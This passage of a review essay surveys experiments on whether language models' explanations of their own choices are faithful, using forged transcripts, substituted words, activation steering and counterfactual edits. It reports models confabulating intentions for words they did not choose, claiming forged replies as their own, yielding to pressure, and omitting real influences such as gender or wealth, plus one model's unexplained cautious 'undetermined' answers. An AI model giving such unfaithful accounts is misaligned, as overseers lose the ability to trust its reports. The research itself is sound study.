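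The experiment can't establish Wu's conclusion that some models match the claim against the text they wrote, while others reread the original answers. The letter was still in the transcript, so every model could look up its verdict, and rereading the two answers would not reveal which one it had chosen. The models in this version also reached their verdicts without writing any reasons, which may have made the verdicts less firm. A cleaner test would delete the reasons after the model had written them, so that the verdict is the same in both conditions.

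Wu also found that models accepted more false claims when their preference was weak, which Wu defined as disagreeing with a human annotator's label for the pair. Such disagreement doesn't show that a verdict was close, since the human participants in Wu's own experiment agreed with those labels only 56 percent of the time. Running each comparison many times would have measured closeness better.

### Pressure and attachment to an earlier answer

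In a third condition, Wu left the model's verdict unaltered but disagreed with it, writing that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent. Wu excluded two other models because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false attribution. Models that rejected a false account of their choice usually gave up the choice itself when Wu objected to it.

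These are different failures, and the second may not be a failure at all. A model that changes its verdict on request has not misreported anything about the past. The user's opinion is also some evidence about which answer is better, particularly when the question is which answer a user would find more helpful. The result does show that an experimenter who combines a false attribution with a hint of disapproval will mostly measure compliance.

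Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured how much weight models give to disagreement. They asked Gemma 3 12B questions such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3, and measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave the two answers. They then gave Gemma advice from a fictitious second model, stated that model's supposed accuracy, and let Gemma answer again.

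Bayes' rule gives the right size for the change. Suppose Gemma is 80 percent confident in its answer and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy picks the other one:

new confidence = (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

Gemma should become less confident but keep its answer. But when Gemma could not see its earlier answer, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as the rule allows. In this example, a shift of that size would lower Gemma's confidence to about 37 percent and reverse the verdict. Supporting advice moved its confidence by roughly the right amount.

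The same experiment also found an opposite tendency, for Gemma to keep its first answer when that answer was visible. In half the conditions the answer stayed in the transcript, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5 percent when it was hidden. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer, and showing the answer made it overconfident by about 21 percentage points, although the answer added no new information about latitudes. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it.

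Gemma did more than copy. In a task where it only had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. This was a true swap, since the transcript now showed an answer Gemma had not given. Gemma changed the false answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its real answers, and it mostly recovered by solving the problem again. Solving again is easy with even numbers, but two replies about bread have no such plainly correct answer.

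The bias also depended on which model the answer was attributed to. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed it 33.2 percent of the time, about as often as when it saw no answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar result for six open-weight models, which gave up to 26 percent more confidence to an answer in their own turn than to the identical answer in the user's turn. Moving the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for its confidence reduced the overconfidence.

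A model that explains an earlier verdict therefore starts out favouring it, because the verdict appears to be its own. Similarly, people's opinions in the Swedish survey moved towards answers they had never given. A bias towards the verdict could affect a model's explanation whether the verdict in the transcript is real or forged.

### When the transcript is hidden or forged

Deleting a model's verdict removes more than hiding the original card from a person does, because the person's brain still carries traces of having made the choice. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that a standard language model's internal state depends entirely on the text it has processed. If the engineer deletes "short" and runs the model on the edited transcript, nothing remains of the computation that produced that word.

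Shkolnikov illustrates the risk with a guessing game. A user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". When the user later asks for the number, the model answers "7". If the user repeats the game with no randomness until that last answer, the model's state is identical in every game up to the final question. The numbers can still differ, so the model can't have settled on one beforehand. Shkolnikov calls it deferred commitment when researchers treat a later report of a choice as proof that the choice already existed. Similarly, if a model whose verdict is hidden states that it chose the short reply, it may be choosing only now. Such a report can't establish that the model held an answer in advance, although models may sometimes do so.

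A forged transcript raises the same difficulty. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless questions, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters. They kept only the questions a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. Then they wrote a reply in the model's name that argued for the other option, and asked the model for one final answer. Afterwards they asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text.

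Claude Opus 4.5 identified about 9 percent of these forged replies. In another 28 percent of cases, it went back to its usual preference but claimed the forged reply as its own. When the researchers forged the start of its reasoning instead, it identified 35 percent, and it never flagged untampered text as forged. More leading or detailed questions raised detection of forged reasoning to as high as 95 percent, so the low figures partly reflect how the researchers asked.

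Identifying a forgery and resisting it seem to depend on different things. Having another model rephrase the forged reasoning made Claude models much more likely to identify it, but had little consistent effect on whether they returned to their usual answer. That depended mainly on whether the forged text argued against their usual preference. So the models may detect forgeries by their style and return to their usual answer by reconsidering the question. Neither requires remembering a choice, and the models had not made one in these conversations.

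### Changing a word while the model writes

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) interfered earlier, while the models were writing their answers. Nineteen open-weight models answered 100 simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with another word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", before the model chose its next word. Each model answered every question 101 times, each time with a different substitute, for a total of 10,100 trials per model.

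Three language models judged the results by majority vote. Depending on the model tested, 62 to 97 percent of answers became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, and 12 to 48 percent still gave the right information. The tested models remarked on an out-of-place word in 1 to 46 percent of answers. Overall, they said that a word had been substituted in fewer than one answer in a thousand, and no model did so in more than 1.3 percent of its answers.

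Some models explained the odd word instead:

- Gemma 3 27B found "scarf" in its answer and wrote that it had been trying to be playful.
- Qwen2.5-72B, having apparently written "Rowboat" after giving the number of days in a week, apologised and said that it had meant to write "That's all!"
- Qwen2.5-14B came across "doormat" in its answer about the alphabet and blamed a typo in the user's question, which contained no such word.

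The first two are clear confabulations, because they report intentions behind words that the models did not choose. A model that only calls the odd word a typo gives a more reasonable explanation. Typos are common, and nobody had told the models that software might be changing their words, so a careful human reader would probably reach the same conclusion.

The method is also part of the reason there were almost no correct reports. The software kept replacing "the" while a model tried to describe the problem. One model did write that a word "is replaced", but its attempts to name the missing word came out as "lantern". Stopping the substitutions after the first one and then asking what had happened would be a fairer test.

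Cetoli also measured surprisal, which shows how unlikely a word was according to the model's own predictions:

surprisal = −ln(probability of the word)

In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after each substitution was higher than in the same model's normal answer to the question, by 0.06 to 0.54. An increase of 0.54 means the typical probability of the words the model wrote next fell by about 42 percent. Cetoli concludes that every model registers the interference internally, even when it writes nothing about it.

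### Self-monitoring or ordinary reading

A sentence with "canoe" in place of "the" is hard to continue whoever wrote it, so a less predictable continuation does not show that the model noticed a change to *its own* words.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, provide evidence for this simpler explanation. They took a passage, added one more word that the model considered more or less likely, and measured how uncertain the model was about what came next. Their measure of uncertainty, entropy, is high when a model spreads its probabilities over many possible words. The results roughly followed a straight line:

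relative change in entropy ≈ a × (surprisal − entropy) ÷ entropy + b

The term in brackets is how much more surprising the added word was than the model expected. The value of a, which measures how strongly the model responds to surprise, was similar in three settings: a Llama model about to answer a user, the same model reading web text, and a version trained only to predict text. So an unexpected word makes a model less certain even when it is reading a web page someone else wrote, and this effect is enough to explain Cetoli's result.

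Models respond differently to their own writing in other ways. G. and Lindsey had five assistant models read answers by all five to the same 20 prompts, and every model was most certain when reading its own. The Llama version without assistant training did not show this pattern with Llama's text. But the models were reading finished answers, so they were not remembering writing them. They might have recognised their style, or just found familiar phrasing easy to predict.

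Cetoli's experiment could separate these possibilities by also placing the same damaged sentence in a user's message. If surprisal rose just as much there, the rise would come from ordinary reading. If it rose more in the model's own turn, there would be some reason to suspect self-monitoring, though a model may also just predict cleaner text in its own turn.

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared how well models detect changes to their own reasoning and to another model's. They altered half of the chains of thought they gave to four open-weight models and warned the models that they might have done so. The models' accuracy in detecting changes was usually only a little above the 50 percent expected from guessing. On two of the three sets of questions, most results were no better than chance even when the researchers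 had deleted the second half of the reasoning. On the set where they report the comparison in most detail, no model was significantly better at detecting changes to its own reasoning than to another model's.

The models did well mainly when the change was obvious. When the researchers said they had inserted an irrelevant step and asked where, the models found it 42.5 to 89.5 percent of the time. For a deleted or paraphrased step, accuracy was in the low single digits.

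### Words put in the model's mouth

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey had already tested whether a model uses anything besides the text when it denies having meant to say a word. A Claude model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey forced it to answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident.

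It could have worked this out in two ways. It could reread the sentence and judge that "bread" was an unlikely response, as an outsider might. Or it could check some internal trace of what it had been about to say. To separate these, Lindsey changed the model's activations and left the text alone:

1. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that goes with the idea of bread.
2. While the model processed the original sentence, Lindsey added this pattern to its activations.
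3. The model then "answered" with the forced word, and Lindsey asked whether it had meant it.

Claude Opus 4.1 now disowned the word significantly less often. In one example it said the word was intentional and made up a story about why it had come to mind. Planting an unrelated idea did not have the same effect, so the change wasn't just caused by disturbing the model. Planting the matching idea after the forced word, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant the word, did not have the effect either, so the idea had to be there first. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, which makes it less likely that the planted pattern had overwritten what it read.

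This experiment is the best evidence in this section that a model's judgment about its own output can depend on more than the visible text, since the text was the same in every condition. It does not show that the model remembers an intention. The planted pattern might have made the sentence itself seem to be about bread, so that a model recomputing its answer from the text would accept "bread" as reasonable. Lindsey describes a spectrum of possibilities, from this kind of recomputation to recalling an answer the model had already prepared. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in most of the other models.

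G. and Lindsey tried something similar with Llama. They asked it to think of a food, forced its answer to begin "Haggis is", and had it report whether someone had written the opening. Llama usually identified the forced openings. When the researchers replaced its stored activations for the request with those from "Describe haggis", it stopped reporting a forced opening. This happened even if they made the replacement after Llama had finished its answer, just before it gave its report. It also happened when they left the part of the activations that tracked surprise unchanged, so reporting a forced opening seems to be separate from becoming less certain after an odd word.

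G. and Lindsey take this to mean that Llama compares what it wrote with a stored intention. But the activations they swapped in came from a request for a description of haggis, so a model that only checked whether the answer fit the request would also detect no error. Lindsey's experiment is less open to this objection, because the request stayed the same and only an added idea changed.

### A design for a swap experiment

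No experiment so far varies everything that matters. Suppose the engineer collects 200 pairs of replies and asks the model to choose one from each pair and explain its choice. The engineer then tells the model which reply it chose, truthfully or falsely, and asks why. The engineer can also edit copies of the same transcript to hide the verdict, remove the reasoning, or add a sentence of pressure, such as "I think the other reply is much better".

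The table uses invented results to show what each comparison would isolate. Each percentage is the share of explanations that defend the reply the model had rejected.

| What changes | What stays the same | Invented result | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attribution → false | Verdict and reasoning visible, no pressure | 1% → 3% | The effect of a false claim that the model can check |
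| Reasoning kept → removed | False attribution, verdict visible, no pressure | 3% → 12% | How much the written reasons help the model resist the claim |
| Verdict visible → hidden | False attribution, reasoning removed, no pressure | 12% → 70% | How much the model relies on looking up its verdict |
| True attribution → false | Verdict hidden, reasoning removed, no pressure | 5% → 70% | How far the model follows a claim that it can't check |
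| No pressure → pressure | True attribution, verdict and reasoning visible | 1% → 90% | Compliance, without any false claim about the past |
| No pressure → pressure | False attribution, verdict and reasoning visible | 3% → 95% | Whether pressure stops the model from correcting the record |

This imaginary model almost always resists a false claim about its verdict when it has the full transcript, but it usually goes along with one when the verdict is missing. Its resistance therefore came mostly from reading the verdict. The 30 percent of false claims it resists without the verdict shouldn't be credited to memory, since the model may have compared the replies again and preferred the same one. To estimate how often that happens, the engineer can hide the verdict, make no claim about it, and ask the model to choose again. If, in 15 percent of trials, it picks the reply it first rejected, a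 false claim has raised that share by 55 points and a true one has lowered it by 10.

The table omits the case where the verdict is hidden but the reasoning is kept, because reasons such as "the short reply is more accurate" reveal the verdict. The engineer should also test a true attribution with the reasoning removed, because a model may be more willing to abandon any verdict that has no reasons next to it, even when its choice is reported correctly.

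A model can object to a false claim and defend the rejected reply in the same message, for instance by writing that it chose the short one but the long one does have better examples. The engineer should therefore record objections and defences separately. The engineer should also ask "What made you choose it?" instead of Wu's question about what made the other response stronger, because a model can honestly answer Wu's question without claiming to have chosen that response.

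## Testing whether a stated reason affects the verdict

The engineer's model picked the short reply about bread and wrote that it was more accurate. If accuracy was the reason, adding a factual error to the short reply should make the model less likely to pick it. The engineer can therefore treat the explanation as a prediction and test it by changing the feature it cites.

This test shows whether a factor named in an explanation affected the verdict, whereas an acknowledgement rate shows whether explanations omit a cue that did. A model can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the short reply wins 90 percent of the time when it comes first. Adding an error to it lowers that to 70 percent, and moving it to second place lowers it to 20 percent. An explanation that cites the reply's lack of errors but not its position names a real factor and omits a larger one.

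### A film rejected for a missing date

A model's explanation for rejecting an option is convenient to test because it often names something missing, which an experimenter can add. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave open models questions with short profiles of four or six candidates. Each model chose one, then identified the candidate it had ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacked.

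For one question, Llama-3.1-8B had to decide whether the director of *The Hole* (1960) or of *Nootrukku Nooru* died later, and it chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its stated reason for rejecting another candidate, *The Hole in the Wall* (1921), was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added either a relevant or an irrelevant sentence to the profile and asked the question again in a fresh conversation. The relevant sentence said that the film "was Rollin's final film, as the director died in 2010". This was false, but the model's stated objection was only that the information was missing. The irrelevant sentence, of similar length, described the film as a season of a Chilean league.

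| Sentence added | Profile | Llama's new choice | What the edit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The rejected film | The rejected film | Whether supplying the missing fact changes the verdict |
| Irrelevant | The rejected film | No change | Whether any extra sentence there would do the same |
| Relevant | A film the model had not mentioned | No change | Whether the fact attracts the model wherever it appears |
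| Irrelevant | A film the model had not mentioned | No change | Whether any extra sentence would attract the model there |

Only the relevant sentence in the rejected film's profile changed the verdict, and the model then cited that sentence as its reason. So the missing date apparently mattered, although the model had a much better reason. *The Hole in the Wall* was not one of the two films in the question.

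The main evidence comes from about 380 such items, with three models and four candidates per question. In 25 items, the model switched to the rejected candidate after the relevant sentence but not after the irrelevant one. In 7 items, the reverse happened:

odds ratio = 25 ÷ 7 = 3.57

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.54 to 8.26, where 1 would mean no difference. The result remained significant after correction for the study's twelve comparisons. But the effect is small. Supplying the missing fact changed the model's verdict in only 18 more items than adding an irrelevant sentence did, or about 5 percent of the total.

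Rastogi had designed the study mainly to detect a different effect, namely whether the relevant sentence would also attract the model to the candidate it had not mentioned. The count favoured the relevant sentence by 17 to 6, but the result was not significant after correction (adjusted p = 0.24). Tests on three other models did not clearly reproduce either effect.

The study's strongest result was unrelated to the stated reason. Using questions with six candidates each, Rastogi tested the same irrelevant sentence in two places. In 36 items it drew the model to the rejected candidate but not to the unmentioned one, and in 9 items the reverse happened. The rejected candidate may often be the runner-up, so any edit could tip the verdict towards it. Before any edit, the models gave it an average probability of 14 percent, compared with 6 percent for the unmentioned candidate. However, when Rastogi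 measured probabilities instead of choices, the sentence had the larger effect for the unmentioned candidate, and none of the explanations Rastogi tested accounted for the disagreement between the two measures.

An experimenter who only added the missing fact would therefore attribute to the stated reason some changes that any added sentence might have caused. Even the irrelevant sentence is an imperfect control because it can read oddly, for example when it describes a film as a football season. Among the third of items where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the odds ratio fell to 2.0 and was no longer statistically significant, though this may be partly due to the smaller sample.

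Scoring errors can also distort the results. In 17.1 percent of the responses that could be checked, Rastogi's first program recorded the candidate the model had just rejected as the model's choice. Without the correction to the scoring, six of the twelve comparisons would have looked significant instead of four.

Some stated reasons can be shown to be false without an experiment, by checking them against the profile. In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the model called something missing that the profile contained. A false complaint may still be a faithful explanation if the model misread the profile and rejected the candidate for that reason. That would be an honest error, like that of Bortolotti's shopper Sylvia.

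Asking the models for a reason also produced many of the reasons. In a pilot with 40 questions, the models volunteered a rejection of this kind 20.8 percent of the time and gave one 72.5 percent of the time when asked. The request presupposes that the model ruled out a candidate because the candidate lacked something, and a model that never considered the candidate can still name something. All the rejections in the main study came from such requests.

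Each repeat was a fresh conversation, so the experiment can show that a missing fact matters to a model's verdicts, but not that it produced the first verdict. Rastogi leaves that question open.

### When several reasons would each be enough

If the verdict stays the same when the stated reason is removed, that doesn't refute the reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two components each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. When the input is 1, switching off one component doesn't change the output, because the other is still 1. When the input is 0, switching on either component changes the output. Adding a cause can therefore reveal an influence that doesn't show up when the cause is removed.

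Suppose being more accurate and coming first are each enough to make the short reply win. If the engineer adds an error to it but keeps it first, it will still win, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that accuracy is irrelevant. Adding the error in both orders would avoid this mistake. Similarly, a rejected candidate may have two defects, each serious enough to rule it out, so supplying one missing fact would not reverse the rejection. This could explain many of Rastogi's unchanged verdicts.

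Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. When GPT-5.4 judged whether reviews were positive or negative, removing a sentence changed 0.1 percent of its verdicts, and any single sentence on its own was enough to reproduce the verdict 98.2 percent of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative. They may be right, but the results would be the same if the model had used five reasons that were each sufficient.

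Removing one sentence at a time can make necessary reasoning look useless. Basu and Chakraborty found that Kimi-K2.5 got 96 percent of mathematics problems right with reasoning and 2 percent without it, but removing a single sentence changed only 1.4 percent of its answers. Removing a sentence changed 35 percent of Claude Opus's verdicts on reviews they wrote to contain conflicting evidence, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, compared with 3 percent on reviews with only one piece of evidence.

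### Cutting and corrupting a chain of thought

An older method is to remove part of a model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off a large model's chain of thought after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems. When they instead inserted a mistake and let the model continue, the tasks ranked in almost the same order by how much the answers depended on the reasoning.

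Lanham and colleagues cautioned that a model's stated reasoning may accurately describe how it reached its answer even if the reasoning has no effect on that answer, and may be inaccurate even if it does. They had no independent record of the model's real reasoning to check against.

Later work has also found that models settle many answers early. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped Qwen3-4B after every sentence and found that its answer changed in only 32 percent of queries. After the last change, it wrote an average of 760 more tokens. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that difficulty matters. Two much larger models settled on answers to easy recall questions well before their reasoning showed it, but reasoned genuinely on hard questions.

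The results of corrupting a model's reasoning are harder to interpret than those of cutting it short, because the model may detect the corruption. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted wrong steps, invented facts and random characters into the reasoning of nine models. The models usually recovered and still reached the right answer, often after expressing doubt with phrases such as "let me check". An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored its reasoning, since it may have found the error and corrected it.

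Editing a written reasoning step may also overstate how much a model relies on that step. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had Qwen3-4B follow chains of invented facts and write down each intermediate result. When they replaced a result in the text, the model gave the answer that followed from the replacement 88.2 percent of the time. When they replaced only the activations for that result and left the text unchanged, it did so 76.9 percent of the time. However, this difference comes from small models and an artificial task.

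### Comparing what explanations mention with what matters

An experimenter can also test for false and omitted reasons together by changing each important factor in a question, whether or not the explanation names it. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. GPT-3.5 chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. After the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

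To measure how much a factor matters, Matton and colleagues compare the probability of each verdict before and after the change:

effect = sum over verdicts of [new probability × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)]

The effect is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. For the nursing example, the raw percentages give 0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.74), or about 0.42. The researchers also measure how often the explanations imply that each factor mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between this frequency and the size of the effect across all the factors in a question.

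In another question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping with a bake sale. One asked for help with measurements while the other checked the oven, and the models had to say who was generally incompetent.

| Factor | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
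| The event they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

GPT-3.5 has a high score even though it named one real influence and left out another that was almost as large. GPT-4o always named a factor that hardly affected its answers and never mentioned the men's wealth, which did affect them. It nearly always answered "undetermined" and said the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often picked the man asking for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had made it cautious about social groups. Its explanations didn't mention any such caution.

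Across 30 questions about social groups, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.50, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 and GPT-4o 0.34. The uncertainty is too large to rank the models with confidence. GPT-4o wrote the changed questions and sometimes made mistakes. The method can also fail when factors are correlated, because a removed fact will appear not to matter if the model can infer it from something else in the question.

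### Predicting verdicts on changed cases

If an explanation gives the real reasons for a verdict, it should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of cases involving patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Five other models saw the verdict on one case and predicted the verdict on the other, with and without the explanation. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

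gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, for example, the gain would be one third, because errors would fall from 30 to 20 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, depending on which model wrote the explanations. This is good evidence that self-explanations often contain information about how models decide.

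For most of the cases, Mayne and colleagues used real records that differed in at most two features, because edits written by a language model can produce medically inconsistent patients. Using real records keeps the text natural, but when two features differ, it is unclear which one changed the verdict. The test therefore measures how useful an explanation is as a whole and can't confirm each reason in it.

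Depending on the model, 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, and its stated reason was a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it made the car swerve into the men.

Explanations seem to help people less than they help models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Reading its explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of that increase may have come from considering the questions a second time. Still, some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive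 detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. Accuracy changes ranged from a 2-point fall to a 6-point rise, depending on how the researchers altered the questions.

Training can make a model's reasoning more predictive of its answers, but mostly for the kinds of influence the training targets. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded reasoning that let another model predict the model's answers to changed questions. The predictor's score rose by 35 points when the change removed a cue, such as a professor's opinion, but by only 2 points for more general changes.

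Results also differ between tests on whether larger models explain themselves better. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models' answers usually depended less on their written reasoning. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to propose an edit that would reverse their own verdict, and each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues found improvement with size among the Qwen 3 models but no clear trend among proprietary ones. These results can all be right, because a large model may not need written reasoning to reach an answer but may still be able to name a change that would reverse it.

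A model could pass these tests using only general knowledge of reviews or medicine, so passing them does not show that its explanation is grounded.

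## Whether the one who chose knows more than an observer

The observer control can rule out general knowledge as the source of a correct self-explanation. An outsider with the same evidence is also asked to explain the verdict, and the self-explanation shows privileged access only if the outsider does worse. When Nisbett and Wilson had people judge a job applicant, outsiders explained the judgments about as well as the people who had made them.

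Suppose the engineer with the two replies about bread runs thousands of comparisons and works out how much weight the model gives to accuracy, length, tone and other features in many kinds of text. The model then reports its own weights. A second model, given the same texts and the first model's verdicts, guesses the first model's weights. Both sets of answers correlate 0.6 with the true weights. The first model's report is much better than chance, but it is not evidence of privileged access, because the second model did equally well.

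The tie doesn't prove that the model lacks privileged access, either. The two models may be equally accurate but make different mistakes, in which case the self-report contains something the observer missed. The engineer can check by using both sets of answers together to predict the true weights:

share of the variation explained by both = 2 × 0.6² ÷ (1 + r)

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of answers. Either set alone explains 0.6², or 36 percent, of the variance. If r is 0.9, the two together explain 38 percent, so the self-report adds almost nothing. If r is 0.4, they explain 51 percent. But a second observer might add just as much, since combining two imperfect guesses usually improves on either. The engineer would have to show that the self-report adds more than a second observer's guess would.

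The result also depends on what the observer can see. Nisbett and Wilson's observers had only a one-line summary of each detail about the applicant. When an observer knows too little, an ordinary inference by the one who chose can look like privileged access.

### People choosing homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, gave observers much more information. Their five studies included 1,144 Americans, of whom 723 made choices and 421 were observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third the options were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

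The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each attribute. In the standard model of such choices, people add up the attributes:

value of an option = sum over attributes of (weight × rating)

Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.2. Home A rates 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and Home B rates 0.5 and 0.9. A scores 0.715 and B scores 0.555, so this person picks A. Someone who cared equally about both attributes would pick B. With 100 choices, a computer can find the weights that best fit those choices.

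People also take shortcuts, and the researchers fitted models of three common ones. A person may decide by a single attribute, treat every attribute that matters as equally important, or note which option is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. After choosing, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used each shortcut. The researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it.

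| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who described their whole method correctly (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Average correlation for observers | 0.63 | no observers | 0.32 |

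About half the people in the home studies chose by a single attribute, so they only had to name it to get a perfect score. The second row shows that these people are not the main reason for the high averages. People knew less about their method than about their weights, though they still did two to three times as well as chance. Individuals ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance on both. None of the personal traits Morris and colleagues measured, including people's own ratings of how insightful they were, predicted who would do well.

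Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for more accurate answers, while the choosers had no such incentive. The choosers' reports still correlated more strongly with the fitted weights, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. They explained about twice as much of the variation in those weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. The choosers were also 24 to 35 percent more likely to identify the correct method.

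Experts had not expected this result. The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average guess of 0.32. However, the experts' prediction that 36 percent of participants would describe the method correctly was almost exactly right.

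The choosers may have had an advantage other than introspection. A Manhattan resident might know that she accepts small flats for the sake of location, which an observer would not know. Morris and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background. But the researchers accept that they have not ruled it out.

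The observers also had the hard task of inferring nine weights by looking through 100 choices, a calculation the researchers did by computer. An outsider with the same computer program would score perfectly, because the researchers defined the true weights as the program's output. The study is good evidence that people know more about their choices than another person could tell by watching, but it can't show that they know anything their choices don't reveal.

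### Why earlier studies found less self-knowledge

According to Morris and colleagues, studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs and adds up all the attributes. Only 40 percent of participants in Morris and colleagues' own study did so. Suppose a participant compares two homes by giving one point each for being larger, quieter and better equipped, and the homes differ greatly in size but only slightly in noise. A researcher who assumes that bigger differences count for more will conclude that the participant weights noise heavily, because small differences in noise counted as much as large differences in size. When the participant truthfully reports caring equally about size and noise, the researcher records a failure of self-knowledge.

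The stocking result can still stand, because it concerns a different kind of influence. Morris and colleagues listed nine attributes in a table and asked only about those. They shuffled the positions of the options but never asked whether position had mattered. A participant with a slight preference for the home on the left could have reported all nine weights perfectly and still wrongly denied that position had any effect. Similarly, the shoppers may have known very well what they looked for in stockings, but the pairs were identical, so those preferences couldn't affect which pair they chose. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people to be right about noticeable, plausible causes, and the labelled columns in the table fit that description.

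Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of attributes that nobody has laid out for them, and may prefer not to know about or admit to social biases. Their results are therefore better evidence about someone comparing flats on a website than about someone choosing between job applicants.

### Models that predict their own answers

The best-known observer control for language models concerns predictions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model had to name the second character of the output it would produce if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer was "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

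Models were bad at answering questions about their own behaviour, so the researchers trained them on 30,000 such questions. They then trained other models on the same number of questions about the first models' behaviour, and tested all the models on new kinds of task.

| What the models had to predict | Trained on its own behaviour | Other model trained on that behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of Llama 3.1 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
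| Properties of GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |
| Whether a hint or a challenge would sway Llama's answer | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

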